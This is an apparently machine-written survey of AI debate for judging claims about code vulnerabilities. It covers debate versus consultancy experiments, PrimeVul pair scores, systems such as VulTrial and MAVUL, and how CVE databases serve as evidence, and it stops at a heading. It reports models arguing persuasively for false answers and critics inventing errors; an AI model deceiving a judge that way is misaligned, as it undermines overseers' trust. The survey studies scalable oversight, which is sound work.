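# Grounding debates about code in vulnerability records, documentation and source code

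## Background: claims about code, debate between models, and outside evidence

In AI research, debate is a procedure in which AI models argue about a claim and a human or model judge decides whether it holds. It was first proposed as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Security researchers now also use it on claims about software, mainly the claim that a piece of code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Because a model can argue fluently for something false, designers try to ground the arguments, which means tying them to checkable evidence from outside the debate.

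What counts as useful evidence depends heavily on the claim. Take four short ones:

- "This function can write past the end of its buffer." The function's text shows the write. How far the write can go depends on how long the input may be, and often only the code that calls the function fixes that. One test input that triggers the overflow settles the claim; a thousand inputs that run normally settle very little.
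- "This project depends on a library with a known vulnerability." Here the place to look is a CVE record, a public entry, with a unique number, for one known software vulnerability. The record gives an affected range, the versions that contain the flaw, and somebody has to compare that range with the installed version. Whether the project ever runs the flawed part of the library is a further question, and the record cannot answer it.
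- "This library call escapes its input", so that a database or browser will not treat stray characters in it as commands. The documentation for the installed version describes the intended behaviour, and the library's source code shows the actual behaviour.
- "A package with this name exists." One query to the package registry, the public index from which developers install libraries, answers this.

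Checking whether a package exists doesn't require a debate, but settling the buffer claim may require a long one. Most of the available measurements concern claims like the buffer claim.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original debate game. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may know far less than either model, reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and the models learn by playing against each other.

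Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first model points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither model lists everything relevant to the choice. Each gives the reply it predicts will be strongest, so the exchange follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge only has to assess the point where that path ends.

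Irving and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can handle problems in the class NP by checking a proposed answer directly, and problems in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go, by watching two perfect players debate. They offer this as an analogy, since real models and judges are not perfect players.

In practice, debate relies on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, a lying model loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training favours honesty. The claim may fail if a one-sentence lie takes forty pages to refute, or if the refutation depends on a document the judge cannot open.

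The 2018 paper sets a condition that bears on the document problem. When a question is too large to show the judge, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, but debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. Arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody uncovers the coin. The paper's one experiment met this condition by design. Two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The agents could pick misleading pixels but could not make them up. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

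In an argument about code, the fact that would settle the dispute is often in another function. Suppose one model argues that a copy operation can overrun a 64-byte buffer because nothing checks the length, and the other replies that every caller checks it first. A judge with access to the callers can check this in one more step, but without that access the judge has to choose between two confident claims.

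### Consultancy, and discussions that end in a vote

Measuring what the opponent contributes requires comparing debate with a procedure that has no opponent. The usual choice is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time, so that the judge could not simply trust the consultant. The judges were people, and they answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters, also people, could quote short excerpts, and the software highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late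 2026.

Part of the human result may come from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in experiments of this kind, the advantage of debate shrinks once the judge can read the passage. This may mean that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence, and only partly by exposing flaws in each other's arguments.

The form of consultancy also matters when comparing results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer. Any gain from debate over this baseline must come from refutation, because the judge has already read both sides. Elasky and colleagues use an "open consultancy", in which a model defends the answer it produced. Their debates add a critic, a debater that checks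 another model's answer and says whether it is wrong. A consultant that must argue for a falsehood half the time is an easier baseline to beat than one that argues for its own best answer, so gains over consultancy may not be comparable between papers.

Much of the work called "multi-agent debate" involves no such contest. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition. In some studies, models exchange answers over a few rounds until they agree. Others do not require consensus, and others appoint a judge. The discussion most often ends in a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of discussion from the effect of collecting several answers, and attributes most of the gain in accuracy to collecting several answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a majority vote without discussion raised average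 accuracy from 72% to 77%.

If five copies of a model make the same mistake about what a library function does, a vote among them will confirm the mistake. A debater with a reason to disagree might look for the documentation, if the procedure gives it access.

### Retrieval, and what a judge of code cannot see

Retrieval means finding and supplying documents, records or code that bear on a claim. In the simplest arrangement, a program searches a collection and adds the best matches to the model's input alongside the question. For software, the collection might hold past vulnerabilities with their fixes, the rest of the project's code, or entries from CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness such as "out-of-bounds write". Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, object that many systems retrieve by a fixed rule, such as always fetching the direct caller, and so miss evidence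 two calls away or in another file.

Unlike the judge in the hidden-story experiments, the judge of a code dispute can normally read the disputed function from beginning to end. The judge usually lacks the function's context, which *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) defines as the functions that call it, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses. The libraries and the history of changes are usually missing too.

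Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, took 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" from three widely used datasets, and two of them spent more than 150 hours checking the functions by hand. They confirmed 151 as vulnerable, but the function's own code was never enough to establish this. In 43% to 52% of the cases, depending on the dataset, the answer depended on the behaviour of another function, and in 40% to 47% it depended on the arguments that callers pass in. For example, one function from Google's TensorFlow divides by a parameter that gives a number of splits. If the parameter is zero, the program crashes, but every caller might already rule out zero, and the function's code doesn't show whether they do. Conversely, many functions labelled safe would be vulnerable if a caller used them unsafely.

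Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 138 vulnerable functions, and it put 99 (71.7%) in the group that needs outside evidence. In 60% of those 99, the evidence was in a function that the disputed one calls, and in 19% it was in a caller's checks. The gap between 72% and 100% is probably due to differences in strictness. Risse and colleagues counted a function as dependent on context whenever a careful caller could have made it safe. Claude was given a summary of the confirmed defect, and a function's text may look more conclusive to a reader who already knows the answer. By either count, a judge who sees only the function lacks the deciding fact in most cases.

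### The PrimeVul pairs

Many of the experiments on debate and evidence for code use one test set, PrimeVul. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built it from four older collections of C and C++ functions. The makers of those collections had started from fixing commits, the changes to source code that remove a vulnerability, and had labelled every function that such a commit touched as vulnerable before the change. But programmers often tidy neighbouring code in the same commit, so many of the labels were wrong. Ding and colleagues accepted a function as vulnerable only in one of these circumstances:

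- it was the only function that the commit changed;
- the description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government collection of CVE records, names the function;
- the description names the file, and the commit changed no other function in that file.

They removed duplicates, ignoring differences in spacing, and sorted the remaining functions by commit date. The oldest 80% went into the training set and the newest 10% into the test set, so models are tested on newer code than they were trained on. No vulnerable function in the test set is a copy of one in the training set. A small share of the labels are still wrong. The dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions.

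The most important part here is the set of pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its version after the fixing commit. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) argues that a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. A model that reacts to the general look of the code, such as a parser full of pointer arithmetic, will give both versions the same answer.

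The original PrimeVul paper lists 564 test pairs, while most later work reports 435. According to the project's page, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), the public release keeps only the samples whose metadata the team could retrieve. *ObliVul* (2026) reports that the released sets contain 3,789 training, 480 validation and 435 test pairs. The release also adds links to the commits, the CVE descriptions and copies of whole files, which allow a system to look beyond the single function. Ding and colleagues recommend doing so, and concede that even a person may be unable to reach a verdict on an isolated function.

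*SBVUL* (2026) could fetch the repositories for 414 of the test pairs, and 43% of those came from three large projects: TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Performance on these three codebases can therefore strongly affect the overall score.

### Three measures and what guessing scores on them

A judge gives two verdicts on each pair, so there are four possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each outcome occurs if the judge ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability *p*.

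| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Outcome | Share under guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | cleared | correct | p(1 − p) |
| flagged | flagged | both flagged | p² |
| cleared | cleared | both cleared | (1 − p)² |
| cleared | flagged | reversed | p(1 − p) |

The pair-correct rate, written P-C in papers, is the share of correct pairs. The net pair score, written VP-S or VPS, is the pair-correct rate minus the share of reversed pairs. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the judge calls vulnerable. In this test set, the safe functions are the fixed versions. Some papers report the pair scores as counts. For example, 87 correct pairs out of 435 is a pair-correct rate of 20%.

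These measures identify poor judges that score well on more familiar measures. Fang and colleagues give the example of a judge that calls everything vulnerable. It gets a respectable-looking 0.67 on F1, a common score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of vulnerabilities found. But its false positive rate is 100%, and both its pair scores are zero.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) derives the chance levels from the table. A judge that guesses, flagging any function with probability *p*, has probability *p*(1 − *p*) of getting a pair right by flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the fixed one. This equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)², so it peaks at 25% when *p* is one half and falls as *p* moves away from that value. A judge that flags 80% of functions at random gets 16% of pairs right. Reversed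 pairs are as likely as correct ones, so the expected net pair score is zero for every *p*.

Guessing by fair coin flip gets about 109 of the 435 pairs right on average, and between roughly 91 and 127 in 19 runs out of 20. The net pair score from guessing usually stays within about seven percentage points of zero. A small positive score on this test set can therefore be due to chance.

The net pair score also equals the share of vulnerabilities found minus the false positive rate, which helps when a paper leaves a number out. Pairs with both versions flagged raise the two rates equally, so they cancel out. For example, Fang and colleagues list ReVD, a detector trained from a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters. It finds 74.0% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 58.4% of the fixed ones, so its net pair score is 15.6 points.

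The 25% ceiling assumes that the judge guesses separately on the two versions, but real models tend to give both the same answer. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, against 22.7% for a random guesser, and concluded that it did no better than guessing. But GPT-4 reversed only 8.3% of pairs, while the guesser reversed 24.7%. GPT-4's net score is therefore about +4.6 points and the guesser's is −2, so the model could tell the versions apart slightly better than chance.

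Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern in newer models. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models they tested scored lower, largely because they gave both versions of a pair the same verdict more often than independent guessing would. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. On a larger pooled set of 1,000 pairs, the small open model Qwen3-8B got 20.7% right and Opus 4.8 got 17.7%, but Qwen3-8B also reversed 11.2% of pairs, getting both verdicts wrong, while Opus reversed 1.9%. The net score, which subtracts the share reversed from the share right, was 15.8 points for Opus and 9.5 for Qwen3-8B. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each model saw a single function, with no opponent and no outside evidence.

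## Debate about code with little or no outside evidence

Having a model debate an opponent without further evidence shows what argument alone contributes and provides a baseline score that grounded debate should exceed. Most of the systems described here ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026.

### VulTrial, a mock trial

Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, organised the argument like a court case. Their system, VulTrial, gives one model four roles:

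1. The security researcher reads the function and lists possible vulnerabilities, with a reason and a likely impact for each.
2. The code author answers every item, either refuting it or conceding it and proposing a fix.
3. The moderator writes a neutral summary of both sides.
4. The review board reads the function, the arguments and the summary. It calls each alleged vulnerability valid, partially valid or invalid, rates its severity and recommends an action.

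VulTrial labels the function vulnerable only if the board finds at least one item valid, rates its severity as high and recommends fixing it immediately. Users who worry more about missed vulnerabilities than false alarms can lower this threshold. None of the four roles has access to anything outside the function.

In one example, a function used index values from a file without checking whether they were negative, so an attacker could read memory outside the array. The security researcher reported this and also alleged that the function mishandled unsupported data types. The code author conceded the missing check but pointed out that the function already rejected unsupported types. The board judged the indexing flaw valid and severe, and the type problem only partially valid. The debate worked well in this case, and the function's code contained everything needed to settle it.

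The table shows the results on the 435 PrimeVul test pairs, converted from percentages to counts. The single model reasoned step by step without an opponent. GPTLens is an earlier system with a critic.

| Method | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, GPT-4o | 40 | 43 | 323 | 29 |
| GPTLens, GPT-4o | 44 | 241 | 122 | 28 |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 81 | 179 | 125 | 50 |
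| VulTrial, GPT-4o, tuned moderator | 96 | 154 | 134 | 51 |
| VulTrial, GPT-3.5 | 68 | 40 | 265 | 62 |

With GPT-4o, VulTrial got twice as many pairs right as the single model, but it also raised more false alarms, flagging 229 of the 435 fixed functions against the single model's 72. VulTrial got 81 pairs right and reversed 50. Guessing would reverse about as many pairs as it got right, and would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred runs. The mock trial therefore does distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones better than guessing, although its net pair score is only 7.1 points.

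Widyasari and colleagues report that VulTrial raised GPT-3.5's pair-correct rate by 152%, but the result is much weaker than it looks because VulTrial got 68 pairs right and reversed 62. Most of the improvement came from giving the two versions in a pair different verdicts more often, with almost no sign that the model could identify the vulnerable one.

The 96-pair result came after extra training on 50 pairs from PrimeVul's validation set. GPT-4o produced the training examples by playing the roles with access to the correct label and the CVE description. Widyasari and colleagues kept the correct outputs, removed the answers from the prompts and trained the roles on the result. The debate still had no outside evidence, but the CVE records had helped shape the debaters' training. Training the moderator this way improved the system, while training the other roles did not. The moderator's summaries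 became about 16% shorter, which may have helped the board find the main points.

With the tuned moderator, VulTrial did worse as the debate got longer, getting 96 pairs right after one round, 87 after two and 81 after three. The security researcher withdrew some allegations when the code author disputed them, and the code author also conceded more, from 1.7 concessions per refutation in the first round to three in the third. Both sides gave way without learning anything new about the code, and the board flagged both versions of a pair more often.

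Without the code author, who argues against the security researcher, VulTrial got 63 pairs right instead of 96, and the share of pairs with both versions flagged rose from 35% to 64%. The security researcher raises about four allegations per function, and the board accepts too many of them when nobody objects. Widyasari and colleagues also report that VulTrial got only 32 pairs right without the moderator, but this figure may be a copying error, because all four outcome shares match, to two decimal places, those of another configuration in which three roles had extra training.

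### GPTLens, where the critic decides

VulTrial's separate review board was a response to GPTLens, which *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023) introduced for programs that run on a blockchain. In GPTLens, an auditor proposes vulnerabilities and a critic scores each one for correctness, severity and profitability to an attacker. The auditor cannot reply, and the critic's scores determine the verdict.

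In the paper's case study, the auditor made three allegations about one contract. One was a real vulnerability, and the critic gave it the highest score. The critic gave the other two low scores. One of these overlooked a condition in the code, and the other assumed that two transactions could interfere with each other, although the Ethereum blockchain executes transactions one at a time. The critic could read the condition in the contract, but the rule about transactions came from the model's memory. A critic that knew less about Ethereum might have accepted the allegation about interference.

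To test GPTLens on PrimeVul, Widyasari and colleagues replaced "smart contract" with "code" in its prompts. They used two auditors, which together usually produced six allegations per function. The final score, from 0 to 9, is weighted half on correctness and a quarter each on severity and profitability, and a function counts as vulnerable at 5 or above. An allegation with 2 for correctness and 9 for both other measures therefore scores 5.5 and passes, even though the critic rated it as probably wrong. The median score with GPT-4o was 6.75, and GPTLens flagged both versions in 55% of pairs. This formula may have contributed as much to its poor result as the lack of a reply did.

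### Debating only disagreements, and a neutral reviewer

In *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that assigning courtroom roles to one model adds little variety to its reasoning. Their system, ReasonVul, has three agents that examine a function separately. The first, running on Phi-4, checks it against secure-coding rules. The second, on Llama 4, compares it with a similar past vulnerability. The third, on DeepSeek-V3, generates possible attacks and looks for code that would allow them. The agents debate only if their verdicts differ, for at most two rounds. If they still disagree, ReasonVul classifies the function as safe.

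ReasonVul got 40.0% of the PrimeVul pairs right, against 22.1% for the tuned VulTrial, and reversed the labels in almost none. Two of its agents retrieve outside text and the two systems use different underlying models, so the gain doesn't come purely from argument. However, removing the agent that retrieves nothing lowered the score most, to 24.6%.

Peng and colleagues report that debate correctly settled 389 of the 542 functions on which the agents first disagreed, while a majority vote would have correctly settled only 49. The number for voting is inconsistent with their other figures. The three agents' separate accuracies amount to 1,526 correct first verdicts on the 870 functions. The system's final accuracy implies that all three agents were right from the start on 218 functions, which accounts for 654 of those verdicts and leaves 872 for the 542 disputed functions. Each disputed function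 has either one or two correct verdicts, so the majority must have been right on 330. By this calculation, debate correctly settled 59 more functions than voting would have, a useful gain but far smaller than the 340 implied by the reported figures.

*MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hostile opponent with a neutral reviewer. An analyst examines the function, and a "security architect" says whether it agrees and, if not, what the analyst should check. Li and colleagues chose a neutral role because an adversarial architect sometimes kept objecting to details even when it accepted the conclusion, which prevented agreement. The analyst can also look up the functions that call the disputed one and the functions it calls, which gives MAVUL some outside evidence.

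On 200 pairs with GPT-4o, extra rounds raised MAVUL's pair-correct rate from 3.5% after one round to 17.5% after three. MAVUL may differ from VulTrial here because its analyst can fetch more code after each objection, whereas VulTrial's rounds repeat an argument over the same text. Without the lookups, MAVUL scored 9.0%.

These scores come from a stricter test than usual, in which a model with access to the CVE description and the fix checks whether the system found the actual vulnerability. On labels alone, VulTrial got 22.0% of these pairs right and MAVUL 24.0%. Under the stricter test, VulTrial fell to 8.0%, so it had identified the wrong vulnerability in most of the pairs it labeled correctly. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the same test counted 33.5% of MAVUL's pairs as reversed, which would mean MAVUL reported the real flaw more often after it was fixed than before. The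 checking model more likely made mistakes, although Li and colleagues found it over 95% accurate on a sample of 50 pairs.

### Problems where the judge can see everything

A wrong verdict on PrimeVul may come from a bad argument or from a fact that nobody could see. Elasky and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing tasks that the judge can, in principle, settle from the material provided. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver uses examples to work out how one coloured grid turns into another.

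A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic running on the same model agrees or disagrees, and the two then argue for two rounds. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argues alone. Hidden tests and exact target grids supply the true answers for scoring, but the judge cannot run the code or see the grids.

The gains below are in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that approves everything scores badly on this measure. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample, in the verdicts it got right.

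| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

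The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, but the other two differences are not. Debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts.

One condition Elasky and colleagues use to explain the split is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the bottom two rows, the critic had practically no such advantage. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so being better at checking isn't enough.

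The judge must also treat the critic's statements as claims to check. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's code accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the code. When the critic argued that the code's lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out the smallest possible total itself. It then built a new example that asked for three nodes and a total of three, and saw that the minimum for three nodes is five.

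The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special case for zero that the code did not contain. The critic had also misreported the output as 0. Running the program once would have corrected both of them, since it prints 4 and the right answer is 1.

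Critics also invented errors. They rejected correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of all the programming debates, but correct grids in at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates. In one case the critic traced a program by hand, left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the trace. A false trace can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program, whereas a false rule about a grid tends to contradict the worked examples.

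The rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after the opening statement cut the cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2. Adding a second consultant did not reliably improve on using one, so the benefit came from independent checking and not simply from more text.

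The size of the benefit depends on the judge. A simpler judge prompt cut the larger Qwen pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate barely changed. Using the debaters' own model as the judge reduced the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The critic therefore seems to make up for something the weaker judge cannot do alone, and to help less when the judge is better.

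With only five pairings, the two conditions are a plausible explanation but far from proven. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Another model, Claude Opus, produced the checking rates by reviewing the transcripts, and no person has tested its reliability. Still, the gpt-oss judge's drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by small reviewing errors.

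### The earlier negative result

Three months earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results from a similar experiment. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. Across 16 combinations of task, model and format, debate was worse than consultancy in 11, no different in four and better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without any arguments, worked at least as well as debate or consultancy in nearly every case.

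The worst results came when two GPT-5-mini debaters defended separate solutions to a programming task. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% with no arguments. When both solutions were wrong, it reached the right verdict in 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave on the answers alone, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that a judge watching two confident models answer each other's objections tends to assume one of them must be right.

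The later paper offers faults in the programming benchmark as another explanation. One task specified a series of dates from 1 to 10 January, inclusive, but its test required nine entries. Two debaters who wrote correct code for ten entries, and a judge who approved it, would all count as wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had already found 171 broken tests and 208 ambiguous specifications among 1,140 tasks. A fuller review by Elasky and colleagues flagged problems in 646. Such faults help a critic, since it can truthfully say that correct code will fail the test.

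Faulty tests cannot explain all 11 losses, though. Only eight of the 16 combinations used programming tasks, so at least three losses were on puzzles, which are scored by comparing grids exactly. The judges in February were also small models, and the small Qwen3-4B judge gained nothing from debate in the later study either. Weak judges and faulty tests probably both contributed.

The one encouraging result in February was that debate improved on the puzzles, and consultancy did not, when each debater wrote four versions of a speech and an automatic score picked the best. In the one combination where debate beat consultancy, debate's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, while consultancy's fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Training debaters might have a similar effect, but choosing among speeches cannot correct a wrong solution.

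### Judges who cannot program

Two older pilots had a much wider gap in expertise. In 2024, researchers at New York University recruited five people with no programming experience to judge arguments about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to choose the real output. In debates, two models defended one output each, and in consultancies a single model defended an output chosen at random. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, and the second used Claude 3 Opus and harder questions.

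The judges had a search box to check the models' statements, but they visited an average of only 0.95 websites per case in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second. Some worked through the function by hand. Others judged the debaters' conduct, looking for contradictions or evasive answers. One judge trusted a consultant because it kept giving the same evidence however the question was phrased. The consultant was right, but this check would not have exposed one that lied consistently.

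The researchers abandoned the design because the models argued poorly for false answers. One consultant, assigned to defend the claim that "Hello world" contains a sentence beginning with the word "I", said that the function worked metaphorically. A debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception. On the harder questions, even the models defending the right answer made too many mistakes.

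The experiment was meant to test whether debate protects people from a persuasive expert who is wrong. If people can already tell when a consultant is being dishonest, there is little to protect them from, and their accuracy cannot show whether debate works. The researchers therefore did not regard the pilots as evidence against debate. Ten cases per procedure were also too few to detect a modest difference. The pilots do suggest that access to evidence is not enough if the judge does not know what to look up.

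### What argument alone can supply

An opponent can point the judge to something already in view, such as a condition the accuser overlooked or an input nobody tried. This helps because judges miss such things, and one good objection provides most of the benefit. The judge still has to check the objection, and reading a program is a less reliable way to check what it does than running it.

Debate cannot supply a fact that none of the participants has. If VulTrial's code author says that the callers check an input's length, the review board has no other evidence for it. Such claims can sway the board. When Widyasari and colleagues trained the code author on their 50 pairs, it went from conceding twice as often as it refuted to refuting four times as often as it conceded. The share of pairs in which the board cleared both versions rose from 29% to 72%, and the number of pairs it judged correctly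 fell from 81 to 52. The board was reviewing the same functions and had received no new information about them, only more denials from the code author.

A function's code does not show what its callers do, so even a debater that read the function perfectly would still have this problem. Systems such as AEGIS therefore bring in code from the rest of the project.

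## Vulnerability databases as evidence

Debaters can cite a public vulnerability database when they disagree about a known flaw in released software. These databases contain nothing about code that nobody has examined. The records also vary in quality, because the organisations that publish them often accept the reporter's description of the flaw without checking it.

### From a report to a CVE record

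Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, use CVE-2024-4340 as a worked example. It concerns sqlparse, a Python library that splits database queries into their parts and crashes on input that is nested too deeply. A record like this one develops in stages:

1. Somebody finds the flaw and reports it, ideally to the people who maintain the software.
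2. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation with permission to issue CVE numbers, assigns one. There are more than 460 of these authorities, according to MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program*. Many are companies or open-source projects that cover their own products. MITRE, the US non-profit that launched the programme in 1999, handles much of the software that no other authority covers.
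3. The authority publishes a description, an affected range and links to further information. It may write the description or use the reporter's. For sqlparse, the affected range is every version before 0.5.0.
4. The authority can add a weakness type from CWE and a severity score from 0 to 10. The type here is CWE-674, uncontrolled recursion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the programme, can add missing details in a separate part of the record.
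5. The National Vulnerability Database copies the record and may add its own score, weakness type and product list.

None of these steps requires anybody to reproduce the flaw. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other authorities that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code work on an "honor system". They often lack the money, software or details to check a report. A project that becomes its own authority avoids this problem because the people who know the code write the record, but a company in that position may have a motive to play down its flaws.

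### What the main databases add

| Database | Run by | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | MITRE, overseen by CISA | The shared number, a description, affected versions and links |
| National Vulnerability Database | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Severity, weakness type and a searchable product list, for some records |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Affected versions under the package names that developers use, including some flaws with no CVE number |
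| OSV | Google | Affected ranges for open-source packages, as version numbers or as commits |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog | CISA | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | European identifiers and advisories, linked to CVE numbers |

For a claim about a version, the databases differ mainly in how they name software. The National Vulnerability Database uses its own vendor and product names, so a program that starts from a list of installed Python packages has to match those names to the packages. GitHub and OSV use each package's registry name, so the program can match them directly. OSV can also list the commits that introduced and removed a flaw, which helps when a copy of the source code has no version number.

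The databases copy much of their content from one another, so agreement between them may add no evidence. GitHub imports many entries automatically and marks the ones its staff have reviewed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the European database builds on CVE numbers. If one debater cites the National Vulnerability Database and another cites an unreviewed GitHub entry, both may be relying on the same unchecked submission. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws is an exception, because an entry requires evidence of real attacks.

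### Which claims each field can support

An affected range supports the claim that a particular version is affected. For example, sqlparse 0.4.4 falls within the range for CVE-2024-4340. Comparing an installed version with the range can still mislead, because Linux distributions often copy a security fix into an older version and keep the old version number, so the package looks affected although it contains the fix. The range also doesn't show whether an outsider's input reaches the parser.

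The weakness type identifies the kind of mistake in the code. For sqlparse, a debater would look for code that calls itself without a limit. The debater can cite the type to support a claim about how the flaw works, but not about how serious it is, because the same kind of mistake can be harmless in one program and serious in another.

A severity score describes a flaw in general and cannot show that a given program is exploitable. The usual scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, calculates the score from answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a user's help and how much damage it can do. The person scoring the flaw answers these without knowing how a particular project uses the affected library.

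Scores are also a poor guide to what attackers do. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that 63 of the 1,093 vulnerabilities Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 were rated critical, but the only one under attack at the time had a score of 6.5. CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. An entry on the list is evidence that attackers have used a flaw somewhere, but not that they can use it against a particular system. A flaw's absence from the list may only mean that nobody has noticed an attack.

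The software security company JFrog judged that 66% of the CVEs it analysed had minimal real-world applicability, according to CIO Influence. JFrog has an interest in a high figure because it sells tools for identifying the flaws that do apply. Still, the result is consistent with how severity scores work, since a flaw can be severe in general but unreachable in most programs that contain it.

The strongest item in a record is often the link to the fixing commit. The commit shows which lines the maintainers changed, which usually reveals the cause of the flaw. A debater can also check whether the installed source code contains the change, even when the version number is misleading. However, a commit may include unrelated tidying, as in the collections behind PrimeVul. It also proves only that the maintainers changed something, and they may have been fixing a bug with no effect on security.

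Ullah and colleagues measured how often AI agents could reproduce a vulnerability from its CVE record and the links in it. In their system, CVE-Genie, the agents collect the source code, advisories and fixing commits, rebuild the vulnerable version and try to write a working attack. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, reproduced none without CVE-Genie. The records for the other 413 may still be accurate, since old software can be hard to rebuild and some attacks are hard to write.

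Missing fields in vulnerability records make flaws much harder to reproduce. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux software. Missing fields reduced their success rate by up to 44%.

### How often fields are missing or wrong

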